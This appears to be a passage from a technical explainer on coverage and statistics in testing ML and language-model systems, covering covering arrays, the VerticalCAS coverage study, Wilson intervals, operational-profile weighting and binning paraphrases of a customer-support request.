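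A tester can do better than random by using a *covering array*, a small set of tests chosen so that every combination of *t* values appears at least once. Suppose a customer's message can be short or long and polite or angry, and the customer can be new or returning. There are eight cells, but four tests cover all twelve pairs:

| Test | Length | Tone | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Polite | New |
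| 2 | Short | Angry | Returning |
| 3 | Long | Polite | Returning |
| 4 | Long | Angry | New |

Testing every pair of values takes fewer tests than testing every combination, and the difference grows with the number of dimensions. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on the long-term fairness of systems that use machine learning, gives the example of ten settings with two values each. These settings have 1,024 combinations, but 12 tests are enough to cover every pair of values.

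The four tests above never combine a long message, an angry tone and a returning customer. If the assistant fails only on that combination, it passes all four, even though they achieve 100% 2-way coverage. Testers who rely on 2-way coverage therefore assume that such failures are rare. This assumption has some support in ordinary software, where Cody and colleagues cite evidence that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. However, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) puts "a few" at two, three or four, not only two.

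For machine learning, the evidence is mixed. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested classifiers on images and text altered in several ways at once. Three alterations with six levels each (counting "none" as a level) give 216 combinations: one with no alteration, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. They ran only the tests with one or two alterations and trained a second model to predict the rest. On five classification tasks, it predicted accuracy under three or four alterations with an overall error below 7%. This suggests that average accuracy depends mostly on simple interactions, but it doesn't show that 2-way tests find the individual inputs that fail.

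Covering arrays can miss many failures that appear only when disturbances are combined. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) audits models that answer questions about images. It combines five kinds of image disturbance with five kinds of text disturbance, each at four strengths, giving 400 joint conditions. A covering array of 25 tests includes every pair of values from the four factors (image disturbance, image strength, text disturbance and text strength). On two Qwen models, such arrays found only 53–57% of the questions that passed every single-disturbance test but failed under some combination.

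Another set of 25 tests, which used both disturbances at full strength for each of the 25 pairings, found more of the failures (65–68%) despite having much lower coverage. It includes only 46 of the 121 possible pairs of values, a 2-way coverage of 38%, because it leaves out all the lower strengths. Even so, 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 full-strength tests failed under some other combination.

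The way a tester describes the conditions also changes how many tests 2-way coverage requires. Wan and Wang point out that a tester could use only two factors, image variant and text variant, with 20 values each. Covering every pair then takes all 400 tests instead of 25. A report of "100% 2-way coverage" could refer to either the 25 tests or the 400.

Another objection is that many possible combinations never occur in real inputs, so it may not matter whether the tests include them. Cody and colleagues respond with set difference combinatorial coverage, the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four properties. For images rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% when the training images contained all of an image's pairs of properties, and 18% when at least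 one pair was missing.

This result depended on the choice of properties. One property was an image's position on a map that a separate network produced and the researchers divided into 25 squares. In initial experiments without this property, coverage did not correlate with errors, because the other properties hardly change when an image is rotated. Cody and Freeman later applied the measure to six datasets, dividing each continuous feature into five bins. They found a relationship between coverage and errors in most cases, but its strength varied considerably between datasets.

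### The VerticalCAS study

In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each. The number of divisions on each dimension should follow from the "granularity required", but the guidance gives no method for working this out. EASA accepts that assessing completeness takes extensive expert judgement in most cases.

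The same guidance asks applicants to evaluate a model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", which seems to mean 2-way coverage. The number of combinations to test can differ enormously between the two requirements. The rules are still developing. EASA (2026) lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications and a proposed third issue of the guidance, published in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August.

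A team at the German Aerospace Center tried to turn the demand for completeness into a calculation. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, the team counts a cell as covered if at least one data point falls in it, and calls coverage sufficient only at 100%. It applied this to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft (the "intruder") by changing their vertical speed. Five variables describe each situation:

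| Variable | Range | Original bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the pilot's aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical speed of the intruder | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest point of approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Advice given in the previous step | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

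The original bins form 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. They contain only 19,280 pairs of values, so a requirement to cover all pairs would be far easier to meet. The team aimed to cover every cell, but first reduced the number of cells to 192,000 by giving the last advice and the intruder's vertical speed one bin each.

The team then removed cells that it considered impossible or harmless, using two constraints. One is a limit on altitude. If the aircraft are far apart vertically and only seconds from their closest approach, they cannot get close enough to collide. The team defines a near collision as a vertical gap of 100 feet or less, and assumes that the intruder flies level. The pilot's aircraft can close the gap by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest relevant difference in altitude is therefore

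h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ)

With 10 seconds left, for example, the limit is 633 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range remains relevant. The other constraint removes situations where the aircraft are already moving apart because the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. Together, the two constraints left 76,416 cells.

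The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations that were not designed for full coverage. The rows fell in 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, a coverage of 3.36%. If each row had fallen in a cell chosen uniformly at random, only about seven cells would have been empty.

After the team applied the constraints, coverage fell to 2,001 of 76,416 cells, or 2.62%, because the constraints removed 60% of all cells but 69% of the covered ones. They also cut the number of untested cells from 185,545 to 74,415, so much less work remained, even though a tester who looked only at the percentage would think they had made things worse.

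### Physics and judgement in the reduction

The team calls its reduction conservative and says it discards no safety-relevant combination. The claim is easier to assess one step at a time. Of the counts below, the one after the altitude limit is an estimate from the formula, and the others follow from the team's figures.

| Step | Cells left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all five variables into bins | 55,296,000 | Expert judgement about bin sizes |
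| Use one bin for the previous advice | 6,144,000 | Judgement about what the analysis is for |
| Use one bin for the intruder's vertical speed | 192,000 | The existing simulations kept it fixed |
| Apply the altitude limit | About 152,800 | Physics, if the intruder flies level |
| Remove aircraft moving apart | 76,416 | Physics, if the intruder flies level, and a judgement that these situations are harmless |

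Most of the reduction came from the judgement to give two variables one bin each, which divided the number of cells by 288. The constraints divided it by about 2.5.

The bin sizes are based on expert knowledge. The altitude bins are 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. For the demonstration, the team assumes that every part of a variable's range matters equally, but notes that this may not be true of the time to closest approach. Advice is more useful when the pilot still has time to react than a fraction of a second before a collision, so the earlier period might need finer bins. Halving the height of the altitude bins alone would double the number of cells.

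The team merged the nine values of the previous advice because that variable is used to keep the advice from switching back and forth, and the analysis was about the aircraft's positions and movements. That limit is reasonable, but a test with any one previous advice now counts for all nine, so the coverage figure can't be used to tell whether anyone tested how the system changes its advice.

The intruder's vertical speed is a more serious case. The team gave it one bin because the simulations kept it fixed, which is like ending the paraphrase range at 0.8 because the tests stopped there. The data would cover between 0.01% and 0.11% of the original 55 million cells, depending on how many previous advisories appeared in each situation.

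Both constraints also depend on this choice. If the intruder can climb or descend as fast as the pilot's aircraft, the two aircraft can close the gap twice as quickly. The altitude limit at 10 seconds is then 1,167 feet instead of 633, and the whole range becomes relevant from about 13 seconds. The team says the calculation would then need to use the sum of both aircraft's speeds.

The rule about aircraft moving apart can fail altogether. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 300 feet below the intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, while the intruder descends at 3,000 feet per minute. The rule treats the aircraft as moving apart, but they would reach the same altitude in about seven seconds.

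Even with a level intruder, calling these situations harmless is a judgement. It assumes the pilot keeps going, but VerticalCAS is meant to change what the pilot does. A faulty version might tell a pilot who is safely descending away from the intruder to climb. If the rule had removed every cell where that fault could occur, the tester would have no reason to look for it. By the estimate above, this rule removes about 76,400 cells, almost twice as many as the altitude limit.

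The method is still useful because it gives engineers a list of untested cells to turn into new simulations and lets reviewers see and challenge each assumption. The team also says that coverage is "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

### What a covered fraction guarantees

Even if every test passes, it isn't obvious what a coverage of, say, 96% guarantees. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026), which is about models that grade steps of reasoning, answers this mathematically for any division into a finite number of cells.

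They give each cell a severity from 0 to 1, defined as the worst outcome that any input in the cell can produce. Suppose engineers have repaired a share ρ of the cells and have established that severity in these is at most ε. Let U be the highest severity that the other cells had before the repair, and ζ the largest increase that the repair caused in any of them. Shihab and Afrin prove three limits:

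- The highest severity in any cell is at most ε or U + ζ, whichever is larger.
- The average severity is at most ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ).
- The share of cells with a severity above ε is at most 1 − ρ.

A higher ρ improves the limits on the average and on the share of bad cells (the "tail"). However, ρ does not appear in the limit on the worst cell, which depends on how bad the remaining cells are. Shihab and Afrin prove that covering a large share of the cells, such as 96%, does not guarantee removing most of the worst-case risk. If all cells start with the same high severity and engineers repair all but one perfectly, the worst severity is unchanged, however many cells there are.

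An artificial grid of 24 × 24 = 576 cells with known severities illustrates this. A few regions are severe and most are mild, and the highest severity is 1. As a search visits more cells, each visited cell counts as repaired and its severity is set to 0.0167.

| Share of cells covered | Highest severity left |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.0000 |
| 55% | 0.9542 |
| 82% | 0.9542 |
| 96% | 0.6162 |
| 99.8% | 0.1490 |
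| 100% | 0.0167 |

As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the search covered more than 150 further cells without reducing the worst case. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells were left, and the worst had a severity of 0.6162. The average severity at that point was at most 0.96 × 0.0167 + 0.04 × 0.6162, or about 0.04. This could satisfy someone who cares about typical performance, but not someone worried about a rare catastrophe.

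The average also treats all cells as equally important. If the uncovered 4% of cells received 30% of real use, the same calculation would guarantee only that the average severity is at most about 0.20. Shihab and Afrin give a version of the theorem that weights each cell, which they prefer when some cells are more common than others.

These guarantees require much more than ordinary coverage. Engineers have to know a limit on how bad the outcome can be in each repaired cell, and a single passing test doesn't establish that limit unless the cell is homogeneous. In the artificial grid, the researchers set the severity of each visited cell themselves. Even 100% coverage in the VerticalCAS study would not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

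### The covering radius

To limit the worst case without knowing the worst outcome in every cell, a tester needs to know how far the untested inputs are from the tested ones. Shihab and Afrin use the *covering radius*, the largest distance from any possible input to its nearest test. For a set of tests B and a distance measure d, it is

r(B) = sup_z min_{b ∈ B} d(z, b)

where *z* ranges over all possible inputs, and "sup" is essentially the maximum. The tester also needs a limit L on how fast the severity can change: if two inputs are a distance d apart, their severities must differ by at most L × d. If every tested input has a severity of at most ε, then the severity of any input is at most

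ε + L × r(B)

The bound holds because every input has a test within distance r(B), that test has severity at most ε, and severity can rise by at most L × r(B) between the test and the input.

Two sets of tests with the same coverage can have very different covering radii. Suppose a tester divides paraphrase distance into 100 equal bins and covers 80 of them. If every fifth bin is empty, no point on the scale is more than 0.02 from a test. If the 20 empty bins are all at the far end, as in the company's tests, the point at 1.0 is at least 0.2 from the nearest test. Both sets have 80% coverage, but the second leaves much more room for the assistant's behaviour to change.

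The company's tests give no useful guarantee in the gap. Between neighbouring tenths, the measured failure rate rises by up to 20 percentage points. If this were the fastest possible change, L would be 2, and the failure rate could rise by another 40 points or more between the last test and 1.0. That could take it from 60% in the last tested tenth to 100%. With tests at 50 evenly spaced distances across the whole scale, the radius would be 0.01 and the allowance only 2 points.

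That calculation makes two generous assumptions. It treats the measured failure rates as exact, though the company ran each wording only once. Shihab and Afrin show that any error in measuring the tested inputs must be added to the limit. The calculation also assumes that L is known. Tests can show that behaviour changes at least as fast as some rate, but they can't rule out a faster change between two tested inputs. For some systems, an engineer may be able to derive L from physics or the design, but nobody has a way to derive it for how an assistant reacts to rewording. The earlier finding that slightly different strengths of the same disturbance expose different failures suggests that L could be very large.

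The distance measure can hide differences. Two wordings can both be 0.4 from the standard request and have little in common, such as a formal letter and a string of slang. If the tester measures only distance from the standard request, the gap between the two wordings is zero, and a test of one appears to cover the other. Shihab and Afrin similarly point out that a radius calculated only from the labels of cells doesn't limit what can vary inside them. The measure has to include everything that can affect the result.

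Each additional property increases the number of tests needed for a small radius. On a single dimension from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced tests put every input within 0.05 of a test. Keeping every input that close on each dimension takes 1,000 tests for three dimensions and 10 billion for ten.

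## Computing the pass rate

Moving the cuts after the 600 tests can't change the customer-support assistant's pooled pass rate of 94.7%, but it does change the cell-averaged pass rate, the worst-cell failure rate and the share of cells passed. To calculate the share of cells passed, the tester first chooses the pass rate a cell needs, which is 80% in the table.

| Bins | Pooled pass rate | Cell-averaged pass rate | Worst-cell failure rate | Share of tested cells passed |
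|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal bins | 94.7% | 81.6% | 34% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 5 equal bins | 94.7% | 83.2% | 48% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 10 equal bins | 94.7% | 82.4% | 60% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 3 bins, cut at 0.1 and 0.3 | 94.7% | 93.5% | 16% | 3/3 = 100% |

The equal-width divisions have similar averages because each gives half its weight to wordings beyond 0.4 or 0.5, where failures are common. With cuts at 0.1 and 0.3, everything beyond 0.3 gets only a third of the weight, and most of the tests there are below 0.5. A tester who wanted a particular answer could shift the average further by choosing other cuts. With four cells, cuts at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give an average of 69.3%, while cuts at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give 94.5%, both with 100% coverage.

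Averaging over bins makes some tests count far more than others. With ten bins, one failure between 0.7 and 0.8 lowers the average by 1.25 percentage points, while one failure below 0.1 lowers it by 0.06 points. The average also leaves out the two bins that contain no tests. If the company counted them as failed, the ten-bin figure would drop from 82.4% to 65.9%, but the two-bin figure would stay at 81.6% because both of its bins contain tests.

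Splitting a cell cannot lower the worst-cell failure rate. A cell's failure rate is an average over its parts, so at least one part must fail at least as often as the whole cell. If the company put every test in its own cell, the worst-cell failure rate would be 100%, while the cell-averaged pass rate and the share of cells passed would both return to 94.7%.

### Sampling error in small cells

The worst of the ten bins had 6 failures in 10 tests, which is weak evidence that its true failure rate is 60%. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 31% to 83%. If p̂ is the observed failure rate in *n* tests and z = 1.96, the interval is

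(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which assumes that sampling errors follow a normal curve. It is unreliable in small cells and near 0% or 100%. For the first tenth, with 2 failures in 200 tests, it gives a range from −0.4% to 2.4%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval is 0.3% to 3.6%. For a cell with no failures in 10 tests, the simpler formula gives a range of zero width, which implies that the failure rate is certainly 0%. The Wilson interval is 0% to 28%.

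Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often this matters by simulating 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results. Small cells are common even in well-known benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, which has around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

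The Wilson interval assumes the tests are independent. If the company ran one wording ten times, the interval would apply to that wording and give little information about other wordings in the same bin.

Small cells also make the cell-averaged rate less precise. With ten bins, its standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the pooled rate. The 25 tests between 0.6 and 0.8 account for about 80% of the cell-averaged rate's variance.

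The worst-cell failure rate also tends to be too high, because it is the highest of many uncertain figures. Suppose an assistant fails 10% of the time on every kind of input. If a tester divides 600 tests evenly into 6 cells, the worst cell's measured failure rate will average about 14%. With 60 cells of 10 tests each, it will average about 36%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in measures of how unevenly a model performs across groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people, split evenly into 5 to 150 groups with known accuracies. All six measures they tried, including the gap between the best and worst groups, were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. The measures were too high even when every group had the same true accuracy of 90%.

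Lum and colleagues' correction subtracts the average variance that sampling alone would produce from the variance of the groups' observed rates. Across the eight tenths that the company tested, this reduces the standard deviation between bins from 21.6 to 20.1 percentage points, so chance explains little of the spread. The correction can matter much more in other cases. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns over $50,000 a year and divided people into eight ten-year age bins, the smallest with 0.1% of the test data. The model's success at identifying high earners seemed to vary between age groups, but after the correction they could not rule out that it was the same for all of them.

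That result required a second correction because the researchers put an interval around the variance by repeatedly resampling the data, which adds chance variation of its own. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true variance between 0% and 68% of the time with only the first correction, and between 93% and 99.7% of the time with both.

Partial pooling can also adjust the estimates for small cells using results from related cells. The fewer tests a cell has, the more its estimate moves towards the others. This makes the estimates steadier but can hide a cell that is truly unusual. To measure how bad the worst bin is, the company can write 100 new wordings between 0.7 and 0.8 and use only their results, which avoids the error from picking the highest figure.

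### When the bins decide how many tests to run

Bins do change the pooled pass rate if the tester uses them to plan the tests. Suppose the company runs 600 new tests on the same assistant, with 75 in each of the eight 0.1-wide cells from 0 to 0.8, and the failure rate in each cell stays the same. The pooled pass rate will be about 82.4% instead of 94.7%, because the pooled rate equals the cell-averaged rate when every cell has the same number of tests.

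*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) explains the problem using the example of a system that tells dogs from cats in photographs. The seller guarantees a customer in Germany that the system will be right 90% of the time. The system recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 images.

| Images | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
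|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In the German ratio of 3 dogs to 4 cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would report that the system meets the guarantee and the other that it does not, though neither made a mistake in running the tests. Both would get 90.7% if they weighted their results by how common dogs and cats are in Germany. For any partition, the weighted pass rate is

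Σ wᵢ × (1 − fᵢ/nᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of real inputs that fall in cell *i*. Together, these shares are the operational profile.

Suppose the company's logs show that 32%, 20%, 14%, 10%, 9%, 7%, 5% and 3% of real requests fall in the eight intervals of width 0.1 from 0 to 0.8, and that none fall above 0.8. The next table applies these percentages as weights to the original 600 tests.

| Bins | Cell-averaged pass rate | Weighted pass rate |
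|---|---|---|
| 2 equal bins | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| 5 equal bins | 83.2% | 92.3% |
| 10 equal bins | 82.4% | 92.3% |
| 3 bins, cut at 0.1 and 0.3 | 93.5% | 93.4% |

The cell-averaged rates differ by up to 12 points, and the weighted rates by about 1. The remaining difference comes from the mix of wordings inside the wider bins. In the bin from 0.3 upwards, 67% of the tests are below 0.5, compared with 56% of the real requests, so the bin's pass rate is too high. The weighted rate would be right if either failures were equally common throughout each bin or the tests in each bin had the same mix of wordings as the real requests.

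Weighting can't supply a result for an untested cell. If 2% of real requests were beyond 0.8, the overall pass rate could be anywhere within a range of 2 percentage points, even if the company knew every other rate exactly. Weighting also increases the sampling error, here from 0.9 to about 1.2 points, because the bins with few tests now count for more.

The weights matter more when a system's accuracy varies more between bins. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested several models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. The weighted rates below follow from the accuracies they report.

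| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | If 10% of use is like RACE-H | If 90% of use is like RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 84.6% |

A company choosing between these models would find little difference if most of its questions resembled BoolQ, but a very large one if most resembled RACE-H. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used dataset sizes as weights for their main results, but they warn that such proxies are not suitable for real deployments.

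A real profile can be hard to get. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, note that developers of a new product often have no data on how people will use it, that usage can change, and that different users may have quite different habits. These problems make the weighted rate uncertain, so a company that doesn't know its profile can calculate the rate under several plausible ones. The paper also cites the argument that a program should handle rare inputs acceptably, though a profile gives them almost no weight. That objection is about what to measure, and a tester can meet it by reporting the worst cells next to the weighted rate.

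### Wiesbrock's probabilistic model

Two weights are enough for dogs and cats, but a system that detects obstacles in front of a train needs a weight for every combination of track, weather, signals and traffic. Wiesbrock proposes a *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON. An ontology formally describes the things that can occur in a setting and their properties. Dividing each property into ranges produces a partition, and a PEON adds a probability to each cell of the partition.

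There are too many combinations of properties to assign each probability by hand, so a modeller gives the frequencies for each property separately, such as 10% urban lines and 40% freight lines, and describes how the properties depend on each other. For example, fast lines tend to have gentler curves, and snow rules out hot weather. An algorithm then computes a probability for every combination.

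The tester draws cells at random according to these probabilities, so common situations get more tests than rare ones. The tester then has to pick actual values within each cell. For a cell with a "fast" vehicle, meaning 50 to 150 km/h, the tester might draw 87 km/h, with every speed in the range equally likely. Drawing speeds this way brings back the problem of the mix inside a bin, because real speeds may cluster near one end.

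A company that already has test results can assign each test to a cell of the PEON and re-weight the results. Wiesbrock notes that this changes their statistical significance. The tests must also cover every cell that occurs with more than negligible probability.

An experiment in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* supports the approach. It used a network that classifies images of pedestrians, with a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Choosing test images evenly across the combinations of properties gave a clearly different accuracy. The result was much closer to the reported figure when each property was as common in the test images as in the dataset, and closer still when the sampling also reflected how the properties depend on each other. Rough frequencies from outside statistics worked about as well as those from the dataset. However, the test images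 came from the network's training set and the reported accuracy came from its developer, so the experiment shows that representative sampling can reproduce a developer's figure, but not how well the network would do on a real street.

A PEON also needs a rule for when to stop splitting cells. Wiesbrock adapts the uniformity hypothesis to supply this rule. The modeller should keep splitting until all inputs in a cell are likely to have the same probability of failure. This allows a cell to contain both passes and failures, as does the earlier advice to split a bin only if its parts have clearly different failure rates.

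Wiesbrock concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly apply the rule systematically, and advises making the model as fine as possible. That is good advice for planning which tests to run, but it can backfire when analysing a fixed set of results, because finer cells have fewer tests each and some have none.

### How many tests are enough

If tests come from the operational profile, ordinary statistics can say when to stop. Wiesbrock gives two formulas. To measure a low failure rate *p* to within a margin *d*, the tester needs about

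n ≥ (z/d)² × p

tests, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a failure rate of about 5% to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,920 tests.

The other formula is for checking a requirement. Suppose the failure rate must not exceed p₀, and the tester expects the true rate *p* to be about half of that. Then

n ≥ (z_α√(p(1 − p)) + z_β√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p − p₀)²

Here α is the risk of rejecting a system that fails at the lower rate *p*, β is the risk of accepting one that fails at the limit p₀, and z_α and z_β are the matching values from the normal curve (1.645 for a 5% risk and 0.842 for 20%). If the limit is 10% and the company expects 5%, the company needs about 150 tests with α at 5% and β at 20%. For a safety requirement, accepting a bad system is usually the worse mistake, and swapping the two risks to make it less likely raises the number of tests to about 184.

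The number of tests needed grows quickly as the two rates get closer. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* calculates that checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, requires at least 9,326 tests with no more than 513 failures, even if the tester accepts a 20% risk of each kind of mistake.

These are totals for the whole profile, but sometimes the requirement has to hold in each cell. Wiesbrock describes a train system that may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. If both groups were equally common, a system that missed people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million would meet this limit on average. To show that the system works for everyone, the tester has to check the limit for each group separately, in the situations where that group occurs. In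 the company's case, checking a 10% limit in each of ten bins would take about 1,840 tests instead of 184.

If only the overall rate matters, the tester can use Neyman allocation, which *Outline* recommends, and run more tests in cells that are common or have very mixed results. The standard rule makes the number of tests in a cell proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the cell's failure rate. (The formula in *Outline* leaves out the square root.) With the measured failure rates and the shares from its logs, the company would run 96 tests in the first tenth instead of 200, and 44 between 0.7 and 0.8 instead of 10. The standard error of the weighted rate would fall from about 1.2 to 0.8 points with the same 600 tests. The tester needs a rough estimate of each cell's failure rate to use this rule, so it suits a second round of testing.

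### Finding at least one failure

Everything so far concerns how to estimate a pass rate. Testers also want to find failures so that developers can fix them, and different numbers of tests per cell may be best for that. If a system fails on a share θ of its inputs, the chance that *n* random tests find at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If the tester instead runs nᵢ tests in each cell, and cell *i* has a failure rate of θᵢ, the chance is

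P = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

Suppose a system fails on 1% of its inputs, and all the failures are in one half of them. The system fails on 2% of the inputs in that half and on none in the other. The tester has 100 tests.

| Tests in the failing half | Tests in the other half | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 63.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 63.6% |
| 10 | 90 | 18.3% |
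| 90 | 10 | 83.8% |

Splitting the tests evenly between the halves is barely better than ignoring the halves, while an uneven split can be much better or much worse. If the tester doesn't know which half contains the failures and picks one at random for 90 of the tests, the average chance of finding a failure is only 51%.

The even split's tiny advantage is an example of a general result. Weyuker and Jeng proved in 1991 that if all cells are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure. The two methods are equally likely to find one if the failures are spread evenly over the cells. Most partitions have cells of different sizes, so Chen and Yu (1994) extended the guarantee to any partition in which the number of tests in each cell is proportional to the cell's size, a rule called proportional sampling. They later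 proved that no other rule offers the same guarantee for every program, wherever the failures are.

Exact proportions are often impossible, because the tester can't run a fraction of a test. Chen and colleagues describe a simple procedure for getting close. The tester gives every cell one test, then adds the remaining tests one at a time, always to the cell with the fewest tests for its size. For example, with 20 tests and cells that contain 50%, 30%, 19% and 1% of the inputs, exact proportions would give the smallest cell a fifth of a test. The procedure gives the four cells 9, 6, 4 and 1 tests.

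In Chen and Yu's theorem, a bin's size is its number of possible inputs, but nobody can count the possible wordings between 0.3 and 0.4. For text, the company could instead measure size by the bin's width on the scale or by its share of real requests. If it uses the share of real requests, and draws each bin's tests from real requests, the pooled pass rate estimates everyday performance without further weighting.

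Proportional sampling is a cautious strategy, and Chen and colleagues say they never called it the best one. It usually improves only modestly on random testing. One version divides the inputs into as many equal cells as there are tests and runs one test in each. In an experiment with faults planted in published programs, this version improved on random testing by 7.5% on average and by 27% at most.

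Hamlet and Taylor show why equal cells can't do much better than random testing. Take 50 equally large cells, one of which always fails. One test per cell is certain to find a failure, while 50 random tests find one 63.6% of the time. That is close to the largest possible advantage for equal cells with one test each. In simulations where the failures favored the cells less, random testing was usually at least 80% as effective. In one case with 25 cells, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over the cells, so a tester could run seven more tests instead of drawing cells.

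They explain that a partition helps only if it leads the tester to run more tests where failures are likely. A few cells with failure rates far above average are therefore more useful than many nearly homogeneous cells with unremarkable failure rates.

In later work, Gutjahr (1999) pointed out that testers don't know failure rates in advance. When he treated the rates as uncertain, partition testing compared better with random testing than in studies that had assumed fixed rates. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, also concluded that some earlier claims about partition testing's inefficiency were wrong. Testers still have to decide how to distribute tests among the partitions.

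### Why the best failure-finder gives a poor estimate

In the two-halves example, the tester who runs 90 of 100 tests in the failing half has the best chance of finding a failure, but should expect a measured failure rate of 1.8%, almost twice the true rate of 1%. The tester who runs 10 tests there should expect 0.2%. Either could correct the figure by weighting each half at 50%, but the second tester's estimate would still be very imprecise because it would depend on only 10 tests in the failing half.

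*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares "debug testing", which aims to find bugs, with "operational testing", which imitates real use. It measures how reliable a program is after developers have fixed whatever each method found. Neither method was always better. The one that finds more failures can leave the program less reliable than the other would, if those failures rarely occur in use.

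Suppose an assistant has two faults. One affects 1 in 100 real requests, and the other affects 1 in 10,000, mostly those with very unusual wording. A tester who concentrates on unusual wording may find only the second fault, and fixing it reduces the overall failure rate from 1.01% to 1%. A tester who samples real requests is far more likely to find the first fault, and fixing that reduces the rate from 1.01% to 0.01%.

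This comparison treats all failures as equally harmful, a simplification that Frankl and colleagues acknowledge. If the rare fault made the assistant send refunds to the wrong customers and the common one only made it sound impolite, the company might well want to find the rare one first. It could estimate the pass rate with tests drawn from real requests, run a second set aimed at the wordings most likely to cause serious failures, and report the two results separately.

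## Binning paraphrases by distance

The 600-test example takes each wording's paraphrase distance as given. In practice, before drawing any bins, a tester has to choose how to measure the distance between two wordings, because the measure determines which bin a wording falls in. The tester also has to decide how far a rewording can go before it becomes a different request, since wordings past that limit don't count.

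### Ways to measure the distance

The simplest measures compare words. Edit distance counts the words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) divides this count by the length of the longer sentence to get a number from 0 to 1. Word overlap ignores word order. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter sentence. Subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a distance. The table applies both measures to the request "Please refund my last order".

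| Rewording | Edit distance | Overlap distance | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My last order, please refund" | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| "Please reimburse my last purchase" | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| "I'd like my money back for the thing I just bought" | 10/11 = 0.91 | 0.80 | Yes |
| "Please don't refund my last order" | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 | No |

The two measures rank the first two rewordings in opposite orders. With five equal bins, the reordered sentence falls in the last bin by edit distance and in the first by overlap. The three valid rewordings cover two of the five bins under edit distance (40%) and three under overlap (60%). If the assistant failed only on the reordered sentence, a tester using edit distance would report a failure far from the standard wording, while a tester using overlap would report one very close to it.

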